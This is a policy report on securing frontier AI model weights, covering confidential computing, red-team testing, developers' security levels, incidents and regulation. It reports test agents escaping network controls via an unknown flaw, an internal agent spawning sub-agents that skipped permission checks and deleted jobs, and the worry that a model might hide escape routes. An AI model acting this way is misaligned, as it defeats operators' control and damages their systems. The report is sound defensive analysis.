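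The check detects theft but prevents it only if the developer holds back each answer until it passes, which would delay responses to customers. The team also didn't test a common way of speeding up services, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to approve. Some versions of this may leave more room for hidden data. The check also catches faults in the serving software, so developers have a reason to install it even if no one tries to steal the weights.

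Nobody has published results for this method on a frontier model. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, and the team thanks a colleague for lessons from implementing the method in real-world settings, but the paper's measurements come from the four smaller models.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Encryption protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by processing data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted or isolated from the machine's operators.

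The developer also needs to know that it is sending the weights to a real protected chip and not to software that imitates one. Attestation is cryptographic proof from a device of which hardware and software it is running. In a typical design, the two work together like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and issues a certificate that lets others recognise its signature.
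2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature. It then records a hash of the software it loads.
3. The developer's key server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hashes with its list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can decrypt.
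5. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected area, runs the model, and encrypts the results before they leave.

If someone has altered the approved software, its hash will not match and the chip will not receive the key. This protects the weights against a dishonest administrator, an intruder who has taken over the host computer, and someone listening to the encrypted connections. It is particularly useful to a developer that rents machines, because the cloud provider's staff can maintain a computer without being able to read the model on it. Anthropic has published design principles for such a system, which can protect customers' prompts and answers as well as the weights.

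Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that lets a user read the weights, the chip will still correctly report that it is running approved software. An insider who can add a program to the approved list can also defeat the system. Anthropic's principles therefore cover both the chips and the environment in which staff write and build the protected software.

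### Where the protection fails

The most obvious weakness of confidential computing is physical access. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that current Nvidia chips control access to their main memory during confidential computing but don't encrypt its contents. Encrypting that memory would slow every calculation, because the chip reads the weights constantly. Someone who can get at the hardware may therefore be able to recover the weights. Jain and colleagues are proposing their own defence, so they have some reason to stress the shortcomings of others, but Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to stop. Confidential computing therefore also needs physical security, such as guards and locked rooms.

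Every machine that handles the unencrypted weights also has to be protected. A frontier model is usually too big for one chip, so the developer spreads it over many, and one unprotected chip can expose part of the model. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's main processor to help isolate their memory and verify their code. Thiergart and colleagues, who want chips that don't depend on the host, point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require the developer to trust the main processor.

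A flaw in the chip or its firmware could undo all of this, and the developer may not be able to fix a hardware flaw with an update. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Someone who stole the manufacturer's firmware-signing key, or a government that forced the company to use it, could get a chip to accept malicious firmware. A back door added in the factory could be even harder to find, because the chip might report that everything was normal. Confidential computing therefore reduces the number of people the developer has to trust, but those few have a great deal of power.

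This protection also adds a delay, which Jain and colleagues put at roughly 10% to 20%. They say that most models are currently served to users without the protection. A developer might reasonably accept the delay only for its most dangerous model.

### Hardware that never releases the weights

Banks keep some of their most important cryptographic keys in hardware modules that use a key on request but never reveal it. A similar module for AI would run the model and return its answers but have no function for exporting the weights in readable form, so even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computers could not command it to do so.

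*AI Security Priorities* lists the ten most important areas for AI security, drawing on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The agenda says engineers still have to design and build the module, so its ranking is evidence that the experts want it, not that it works.

Building a protected hardware module for a frontier model's weights would be much harder than building one for a bank's cryptographic keys. A key fits on a small chip, but a large model's weights fill the memory of many AI chips, which must read them repeatedly as the model generates an answer. A separate module would expose the weights each time it passed them to ordinary chips. The protected module would therefore have to include the AI chips and encrypt the connections between them.

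The developer would also need a way to back up the model, train it further or move it to newer machines. Without an export function, a hardware failure could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief could try to use an ordinary export function to steal the weights. A better design would let a module send encrypted weights only to another module that had proved its identity through attestation, though an attacker who compromised one module could then receive weights from the rest.

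Nevo puts hardware security first among the five needs of his proposed national programme for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues still list the timely availability of suitable AI chips as an open question.

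## How is a developer's security tested by mock attack?

A developer can install every measure on RAND's lists and still be vulnerable, for example because it has forgotten a copy of the weights or because nobody watches an alarm. Security red-teaming tests for such weaknesses with a mock attack on the developer's network, buildings and staff. An audit may confirm that the alarm exists, but a mock attack shows whether anyone responds to it.

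### How it differs from a scan or a penetration test

Companies also buy two narrower tests, which are easy to mistake for a red-team exercise:

| Test | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Software checks machines for known flaws and unsafe settings | Unknown flaws, design mistakes, anything that depends on people |
| Penetration test | Specialists try to break into one agreed system, often with its owners' knowledge | Routes through other systems or staff, and whether defenders would notice |
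| Security red-team exercise | A team pursues a goal by any permitted route, and most defenders don't know about it | Flaws away from the route the team took |

The narrower tests are still useful. A scan is cheap enough to run every day, and a penetration test usually examines one system more thoroughly than a red team will. A red team that reaches its goal by one route has little reason to look for others, so its findings are likely to omit much of what needs fixing. A company with weak security should start with the cheaper tests. In *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?*, the Dutch and German central banks similarly recommend that banks reach a base level of security first, partly to keep the number of findings manageable.

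### From scope to retest

Some of the most detailed public instructions for a mock attack come from finance. British regulators have run such tests on banks and other financial firms since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains each stage, and a test at an AI developer could proceed in much the same way.

The organisers first agree on the scope. In CBEST, the regulator chooses which of the firm's services to test, the firm proposes the systems that support them, and together they decide what the attackers should try to do. For an AI developer, the attackers' goals might include reading the weights of an unreleased model and altering a training checkpoint unnoticed. A small control group of senior staff runs the exercise, can halt it at any time, and tells nobody else at the firm. The testers need written permission, because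 without it they could be committing a crime.

A specialist company then spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it from outside. The company writes scenarios modelled on real attacks, and the regulator reviews the scenarios. For an AI developer, one scenario might involve a criminal gang and another a bribed researcher. Real spies can prepare for longer and ignore the law, so the firm partly compensates by giving the specialist company information about its systems and past incidents.

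The testers also need a target other than the real weights, because taking those would create one more copy to guard. The developer can make a decoy, a file of random numbers as large as the model, with a secret phrase at the beginning. Testers can prove they read the file by reporting the phrase. If they get the whole file out, they have also beaten the limits on outgoing data, which a small decoy wouldn't test. The decoy must have the same protections as the real weights, because reaching it on a less secure server wouldn't show that the testers could have reached the model.

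The attack lasts about 14 weeks. CBEST requires the testers to work on the firm's live systems unless there are legal or ethical reasons not to. They usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. If a scenario would end in real damage, they can stop once they are able to cause it. Physical attacks may fall outside CBEST's scope, so an AI developer would have to add them.

Testers often run out of time at an early obstacle. The control group may then give them a leg-up, which the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU* guidance (2025) defines as help for a team that cannot advance on its own and has no reasonable alternative. Suppose three barriers protect the decoy, and the team has a 30% chance of getting past each one in the time available. Without help, it would reach the third barrier only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so most exercises would never test the barrier closest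 to the weights. This matters particularly at RAND's higher security levels, which depend on several independent layers. The final report has to mention any leg-ups, because a team that needed them has not shown that an outsider could get in unaided.

Most of the defenders don't know about the exercise, so they should treat any alarm as real. The testers can therefore record whether and when the defenders noticed the attack, and whether they stopped it. Afterwards the testers interview the security staff and assess their performance. The EU's version of the scheme also requires "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders go through the attack together, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

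Finally, the firm agrees on a repair plan with the regulator, which tracks the work for six to twelve months or longer. The firm should check that each repair works, ideally by having testers try the same route again. The exercise usually takes nine to twelve months, and most of the repairs come after that. A fast-growing AI developer may have moved its models to new machines by then, so it should retest the main routes to the weights whenever those routes change.

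### What the tests of banks have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments with a total of 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. A successful tactic is a step that worked, not a complete break-in. Readers can't calculate a failure rate, because CBEST has no pass mark and the report doesn't state how many firms lost control of an important service.

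The common weaknesses were surprisingly ordinary:

- systems without the latest security updates
- weak passwords, or passwords that staff kept in spreadsheets and shared folders
- accounts with more access than their users needed
- poor separation between parts of the network, including between development systems and those in live use
- badly tuned monitoring that missed early signs of an attack or data leaving the network
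- help desks that did little to check who was calling

The testers most often imitated capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but RAND's first two security levels address most of the weaknesses on this list. Regulators have been testing banks for over a decade, and AI developers are younger and have grown faster, so the developers' networks probably have some of the same faults. Poor monitoring of outgoing data would be especially serious for a developer that relies on catching a slow theft of its weights.

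The EU scheme, TIBER-EU, grew out of tests that began in the Netherlands in 2016 (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A test manager, usually from the central bank, must accompany each test. The tests were voluntary in most countries until January 2025, when the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act made them compulsory for certain financial firms. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) reports that the largest banks under the ECB's supervision must now undergo a test at least every three years. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, according to the explanatory website *DORA Article 26*.

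### Mock raids on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests physical security in much the same way. Every three years, a mock adversary force attacks each nuclear power plant and each of two sites that handle weapons-usable material. NRC inspectors first walk around the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then design scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. The attackers carry simulated weapons and try to reach enough safety equipment to cause a release of radiation. During the exercise, a second group of guards protects the plant against real threats.

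The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2025 lists 30 of 33 exercises as effective, two as ineffective and one as marginal. In the ineffective exercises, the site did not show that it could carry out its protective strategy. In the marginal one, the attackers disabled some, but not all, of the equipment they needed to disable. The report for 2024 lists none of its 38 exercises as ineffective, but four had no clear result. The failure rate has been low for a long time. There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, and Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reports one failure in 23 exercises in 2014.

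Two failures in 33 is about 6%, although with so few exercises the true rate could be from 1% to 20%. These results aren't comparable with the banks', though they look much better. Guards in a scheduled exercise know that an attack is coming, and they only have to defeat the attackers described in the NRC's "design-basis threat", a set of assumptions about an adversary's equipment and tactics. The exercises also test guards rather than networks. Of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025, 41 came from cybersecurity inspections and only five from mock raids.

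Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the failures were. All eight ineffective exercises led only to findings of "very low" security significance, which seems odd for a site that had just failed to carry out its own defence plan. There may be a good explanation, but the NRC keeps the details secret to avoid helping real attackers.

A written description of the attacker would be useful in AI too. If a developer says only that it passed a red-team test, outsiders can't tell whether the testers imitated a lone hacker or an intelligence service. RAND's operational capacity categories could provide that description, because they already specify the attacker's people, time, money and starting access.

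### Tests at AI developers

RAND's benchmarks, like the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, call for outside testing. At SL1, RAND asks only for internal reviews. At SL2, it adds mandatory outside reviews and a bug bounty, in which the company pays people who find and report flaws. At SL3, it calls for continuous penetration testing, trial break-ins at the company's buildings, and the elite red team mentioned earlier, which should pay particular attention to the weights and to the systems that check users' identities.

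A bug bounty brings in many more testers than a company could hire, and works well for public products. But a developer can't safely let strangers bribe its staff or explore the network that holds the weights, so a bounty covers few of the routes an insider or a spy would use. Someone who did find a way to the weights could also probably sell it for far more than the reward.

Developers have also begun to use AI models as attackers, as Anthropic does in its escape tests of unreleased models. The Hugging Face incident accidentally tested OpenAI's security in a similar way, exposing missed warnings and a monitor that wasn't running. A good red team would have reported both failures without a break-in at another company.

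AI agents can repeat an attack after every change to the network, which would be too expensive with human testers. But agents can't physically enter a building, and they need strong containment, or the test may become a real attack on someone else. If a developer uses a model to test the security meant to contain that same model, it also has to consider whether the model might conceal the best way to escape.

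### What a clean result is worth

If a team fails to reach the decoy, that shows only that it couldn't do so in the time it had. Suppose the testers have a 3% chance of finding a way to the weights in any given week. In a 14-week exercise, they would find nothing about 65% of the time (0.97^14). An equally skilled attacker with a year, which is what RAND allows for a standard state operation (OC4), would succeed about 79% of the time. The Bank of England deals with this partly by asking testers what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. Their answer is an opinion, but it is more informative than the failure alone.

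Even with more time, a commercial team could not intercept a country's telephone traffic, threaten an employee's family, put a back door in a chip at the factory or draw on a state's stock of undisclosed software flaws, as a leading intelligence service could. The control group can partly make up for this with a leg-up, which means giving the testers something a state might have obtained, such as an employee's account, and seeing how far they get. The developer would still not learn how easily a state could obtain that account.

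The developer can also influence how hard the test is. If no regulator is involved, it can leave its weakest systems out of scope and hire a team it expects to be gentle. Even under CBEST, the firm chooses and pays the testers, though they need official accreditation. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of excluding vulnerable systems, warning its defenders or pressing for a favourable report. The Bank of England also strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments. An AI developer could adopt some of these rules voluntarily, but a tester who suspected manipulation would need someone outside the company to report it to.

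Secrecy is harder to avoid, since a full account of a successful test would be a guide to stealing the weights. Firms in CBEST remove technical details even from the copy they send to the regulator, and the public sees only anonymous findings for the whole sector. A developer could safely publish more, including the date of the test, the class of attacker, whether the team reached its target, how much help the team had, and whether the developer has since made the main repairs.

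### The case for government teams

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), includes independent government penetration testing in its strictest option, a compulsory regime for high-risk developers. For countries that prefer self-regulation, it suggests giving more developers voluntary access to government testers.

Government testers could use classified intelligence about how foreign services operate, and possibly tools that no company can buy. They wouldn't depend on the developer for their next contract. If they tested several developers, they might notice a weakness in a shared supplier. These are strong reasons to involve them at SL4 and SL5, where the developer's likely opponents are states. A competent commercial team is probably enough to find the ordinary faults that CBEST keeps finding.

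However, an intelligence agency that found an unknown flaw might prefer to keep it for its own operations, and the testers would learn how to steal weights that their own government might later want. A law that set up such a team should therefore require it to report every flaw to the developer promptly.

A government might also become less willing to pay for the tests. The NRC is reducing its role in the mock raids as part of a wider effort, required by Congress and the president, to make its oversight more efficient. After the round that ends in 2028, it plans to watch each plant conduct a single exercise itself. Plant operators would have much more say in how hard the attack is.

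## How well are the leading developers protected now?

On the public evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3 or slightly below. They can probably keep out most criminals, but neither could count on stopping an intelligence service determined to steal its weights. The evidence is patchy, consisting of the developers' own policies, an admission by Anthropic, ratings that two unnamed people described to a newspaper, and several smaller security failures. Outsiders know even less about Google, Meta and SpaceXAI.

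### What the developers promise

Most developers promise stronger protection for models that tests show to have a dangerous ability. In every policy that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares, the developer commits to guarding the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. Developers also set conditions for halting development or release if their protections are insufficient.

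A promise to protect against "increasingly sophisticated" attackers means little until the developer says which attackers it has in mind, because the phrase could cover anyone from more capable criminals to the Chinese state. Anthropic named them in May 2025, when it introduced its ASL-3 protections with the model Claude Opus 4. It promised to protect the weights against politically motivated hackers, organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that attack many targets with established techniques. It excluded states that devise new methods for a particular target, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state.

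Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) requires less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised to address only "basic" insider risk, which it defined as the risk from people who have neither standing nor temporary access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is also meant to stop a disloyal employee who does have that access. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full but fall short of SL3 if it lacked sufficient protection against the engineers who work with the weights every day.

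In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy. It had previously committed to bringing the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. These are the main security provisions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July:

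| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new types | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
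| Sabotage important work that people rely on it to do | Publish its abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk | Restrict and monitor models inside the company, and review their code |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and complete logs of critical AI development | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

In the second row, Anthropic promises less security than it recommends. It thinks that a model able to replace the few specialists who could design a new biological weapon should have roughly SL4 security. Its own plan for such a model is to extend protections that were not designed to stop a determined state. If the model arrived before SL4 was ready, the plan would not require Anthropic to wait, but the company would still have to publish a Risk Report explaining why it thought the benefits justified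 the risks.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all the leading developers. If one paused to improve its protections while the rest carried on, the most careless would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic has therefore made some further commitments that apply only when it is confident its competitors are taking the same precautions. It grants that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

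The last row is also less strict than it looks. Anthropic would consider that threshold reached if, for instance, its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than about five times the cost. It recommends that a developer then show that stealing the weights would not make even teams backed by leading states much more dangerous. But RAND designed SL4 to withstand a state's standard operations, and a model that could replace a whole research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic wants security to match the strongest attackers who are not bound by a credible international safety regime. SL4 might therefore be enough if the most capable states had all joined such a regime, but they have not.

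Anthropic's more ambitious security plans appear in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on protection against the world's best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched them and had set more detailed goals for the work. This is progress, but launching a research project is much easier than building a defence that works.

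### What Anthropic admits

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains the clearest known statement by a leading developer about the limits of its own security. According to rud.is, the company says its ASL-3 protections are not meant to withstand sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard of withstanding such attackers.

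Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to the weights
- a list of the only programs that may run
- physical security keys for logging in
- checks that each device is authorised
- restrictions on where cloud storage may sit
- a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- separation between parts of the network
- central monitoring for unusual activity
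- rejection of sensitive commands from unapproved locations

Several of these controls go well beyond ordinary corporate security, and two of them, two-person approval and strict limits on software, appear in RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4. But the list is almost entirely about computer security. It doesn't mention a cap on the number of people with access to the weights, regular rescreening of those people, or the security of suppliers, all of which RAND expects at SL3. Anthropic may well do these things without listing them. It has also redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six, so readers can't tell which controls have known weaknesses. The redaction is defensible because the caveats would help a thief.

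Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons that would apply to its rivals too. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving at hacking faster than companies are improving at defence. And as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by verifying customers and making models harder to imitate, they should expect more attempts to steal the weights, because theft becomes more attractive by comparison.

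### The ratings reported in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment, according to the version of its story in Daily Sabah.

One critic, Brianna Rosen, spoke on the record in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Rosen once served on the National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves. She said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she considered well below what they would need against a highly capable state such as China. She is now research director at IAPS, the think tank that wants governments to fund better security for AI data centres, so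 she has relevant expertise but also a policy to promote.

Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports the more specific objection that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, because an outside assessor could miss secret controls. But it could just as easily miss weaknesses such as a forgotten copy of the weights or an unmonitored alarm.

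The objection matters less than it might seem, because Anthropic agrees with its critics that its security is not built to stop the state attackers that SL4 is for. They could disagree only about whether the company reaches SL3, and that depends largely on protection against insiders. If the threats Anthropic guards against still exclude employees with access to the systems that hold the weights, "at or just below" SL3 is about what one would expect from its own policy.

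OpenAI has said much less. According to Babel's *FT*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting from July 2025, the company tightened its security after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI had already begun to restrict who could learn about new projects. Staff on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. The company then moved much of its technology onto isolated computers, put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and, to protect the weights, blocked all internet connections without specific approval.

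These precautions are sensible, but the account comes from people inside OpenAI. A year later, the company's own test agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that controlled their network access, which shows that a rule against unapproved connections can fail if the software enforcing it is flawed.

Thiergart gave an earlier estimate in May 2025, noting that it was her own and that no company had published such a rating. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few advanced ones starting on parts of SL4, though some seemed much further behind. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which would break RAND's rules even for SL2.

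Thiergart's estimate and the later ratings suggest that the best-protected companies improved over a year and a half, but by less than one full level. The comparison is rough, because she described the industry and the *Financial Times* described only two companies. Over the same period, attackers gained models that could take over a simulated corporate network.

### Failures short of theft

Nobody is publicly known to have stolen weights from either company, but several lesser failures show how their controls work in practice.

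In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to the company's API. According to rud.is, the key let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of discovering it and closed the route the same day. It reported that the contractors had not accessed any weights or customer data.

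Anthropic could not have cut off a stolen copy of its weights this way. The 90-minute response is reassuring, but the two weeks before anyone noticed the breach are more worrying, because a thief sending out one megabyte a second could have taken a terabyte of weights in that time. Anthropic presumably watches its weights more closely than a contractor's API key, but it can't respond to a theft until somebody notices it.

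A second failure involved the ASL-3 safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and only the contracting firms had vetted them. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, it flagged 62 that were not part of deliberate testing and found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

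The harm was therefore probably small. But for eleven months, a company that takes security more seriously than most wrongly believed that a safeguard was running in one large channel. The same could happen to a control on weights, and an outsider could not tell from the company's policy.

The third case concerned an AI agent inside Anthropic. An employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, although its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of sensitive machines.

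Anthropic discovered this only because the missing jobs were hard to overlook. If an agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing. The company says it aims to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of disloyal people or models, but this episode shows that it was still far from that goal.

Outsiders have also broken into OpenAI. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had done so with the help of Claude. Breaking into the company is not the same as reaching the weights, which should sit behind further defences. But three people at a small firm are much closer to RAND's lone professional hacker (OC2) than to the crime syndicate that SL3 is supposed to stop.

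Thiergart pointed out that a Google engineer stole more than 500 documents about chip design, even though many people regard Google as one of the leaders in security. Documents are smaller and easier to carry than weights, so the theft doesn't show that Google's weights were at risk, but it does show that an employee can steal from a company with excellent software security.

### What Congress asked

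At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to illegally access their weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, argued that no country's security had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of companies. He also warned that China could erase the American lead in AI by stealing one advanced model.

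These are the right questions, because a count of failed attempts would help to show how hard attackers are trying, which the public record of successful thefts cannot. But as the senior member of the minority party, Khanna can't force a company to answer, and a company that disclosed many attempts would embarrass itself while its quieter competitors looked safe. None of the five immediately responded to Reuters, and none appears to have given Khanna a public answer since.

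The potential gain from stealing a leading developer's work grew in December, when the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. American officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Faisal notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Someone who stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them and read years of other people's secrets. The discoveries themselves may also fit on a few pages, so a limit on outgoing data would do little to prevent their theft.

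### Why companies underinvest

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the measures needed for the higher levels, such as disconnecting systems from outside networks, would slow adjustments and improvements to models. According to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, security experts blame the gap on cost, competitive pressure, and the government's lack of involvement.

Thiergart described some practical obstacles. Many of the developers' technical staff are not American citizens, and some of them would be hard to replace. Government security clearances take too long for companies that hire this quickly. Dividing information into strict compartments, as intelligence agencies do, would make research much less productive. The top engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside an isolated data centre.

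A company also has too little to gain from good security, because most of the harm from a theft may fall on others. Let a security measure cost C and reduce the chance of theft by Δp. If a theft would cost the company L and everyone else H, the measure pays for the company when

Δp × L > C

but is worth having for society when

Δp × (L + H) > C

Suppose a security measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10% to 4%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the measure saves it an average of $120 million a year, so a company that cares only about profit won't buy it. The measure would be worth its price to society if a theft also did $3 billion of harm to other people. A stolen model that helped someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid could do far more harm.

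L may also be smaller than it seems. A company whose weights are stolen still has its own copy and can go on selling access, and its customers may never hear of the theft. Customers also have no good way to compare two developers' security, so the safer one can't easily charge more. Developers do have motives other than profit, since many of their staff sincerely worry about catastrophe, and Anthropic's policy is an attempt to act on such worries. But *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on how to protect companies' internal models, argues that developers have powerful incentives to do little more than they do already, and that there is no current sign the government will make them do more.

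Anthropic's argument that no developer can solve the problem alone has some force when several companies have equally capable models, since a thief needs only one of them. If four developers each had a 5% chance of losing such a model in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 18.5%. If one of them made its model perfectly secure, the chance would fall only to 14.3%. Perfect security would help much more if one developer's model were well ahead of the others, because it would cut the risk of a model that capable being stolen from 5% to zero. The leading companies therefore have the least excuse for waiting, and Anthropic has claimed to be one of them.

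The argument is also about pausing, but a developer can do much of the security work without pausing, as the SL5 task force's plan to prepare in advance shows.

### Does everyone need the government's help?

When critics say their security is too weak, developers reply that no leading developer meets the higher standard. This appears to be true, but one would expect it if they all faced the same pressure to underinvest, so it is weak evidence of whether they could do better. Developers also say they can't defend themselves against states without a government's help. Rosen largely agrees, and wants the US government to give them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. But Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the *Financial Times* that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

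Both can be right, because they may have different levels of security in mind. SL5 probably requires a government's help, and parts of SL4 may too. But RAND expects that a company can introduce the SL3 controls within six to twelve months, and most of those controls are careful engineering and management. If OpenAI and Anthropic are still below SL3, the absence of government help doesn't explain it.

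Governments could also make security cheaper for companies without writing the rules. Thiergart suggested offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a given security level, and paying for intelligence agencies to test their defences. Electricity and construction are among the main constraints on a developer's growth, so these offers could make security help a company get ahead instead of slowing it down. They would work only if the government could tell which level a developer had reached.

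## What do laws and official codes require?

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York requires developers to reach a named security level, such as RAND's SL3. The EU's code of practice comes closest, with a minimum set of attackers that developers must plan for, nearly the same ones SL3 is meant to stop. California and New York require large developers to publish how they test their models and guard the weights, and can fine those that don't do what they published.

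### A published plan or a level to meet

A law that enforces each developer's own plan gives developers a reason to promise little, or to make promises too vague to break. If one developer promises SL4 but reaches only SL3, while another promises SL2 and reaches it, only the first has broken the law, although its weights are much safer. The advantages of such a law are that developers know their own systems better than legislators do, they can revise a plan faster than a parliament can revise a statute, and outsiders can compare what different companies have promised.

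The second developer would violate a rule that sets a required level of security. But officials then have to choose the level, raise it when attackers improve, and check which developers meet it. If they define the level as a list of measures, a company may follow the list and still be insecure, as RAND worried about its own benchmarks. Officials can also define it by naming the attackers a developer must be able to stop, and leave most of the measures to the developer.

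The main texts compare like this:

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training operations | The same providers, if they sign | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as California |
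| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including red-teaming | In-house tests, plus independent outside tests with two exemptions | Publish and follow own approach; publish a summary of results | Publish and follow own approach |
| Protection of weights | "Adequate" cybersecurity | A goal that covers at least criminal groups and insiders; listed measures or equivalents | Publish and follow own practices for unreleased weights | Publish and follow own practices |
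| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 5 days for theft of weights | 15 days; theft counts only if it leads to death or injury | 72 hours |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office | Attorney general; incident reports go to the emergency services office | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own; Article 55's fines apply | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

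### The EU's statute and its code

Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate and adversarially test these models, assess and reduce the risks they pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The article doesn't specify which attackers the protection must be adequate against.

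A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and its chapter on safety and security is available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may show that it complies with the Act in some other way, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet Article 55 and show, without relying on the code, that its security is adequate.

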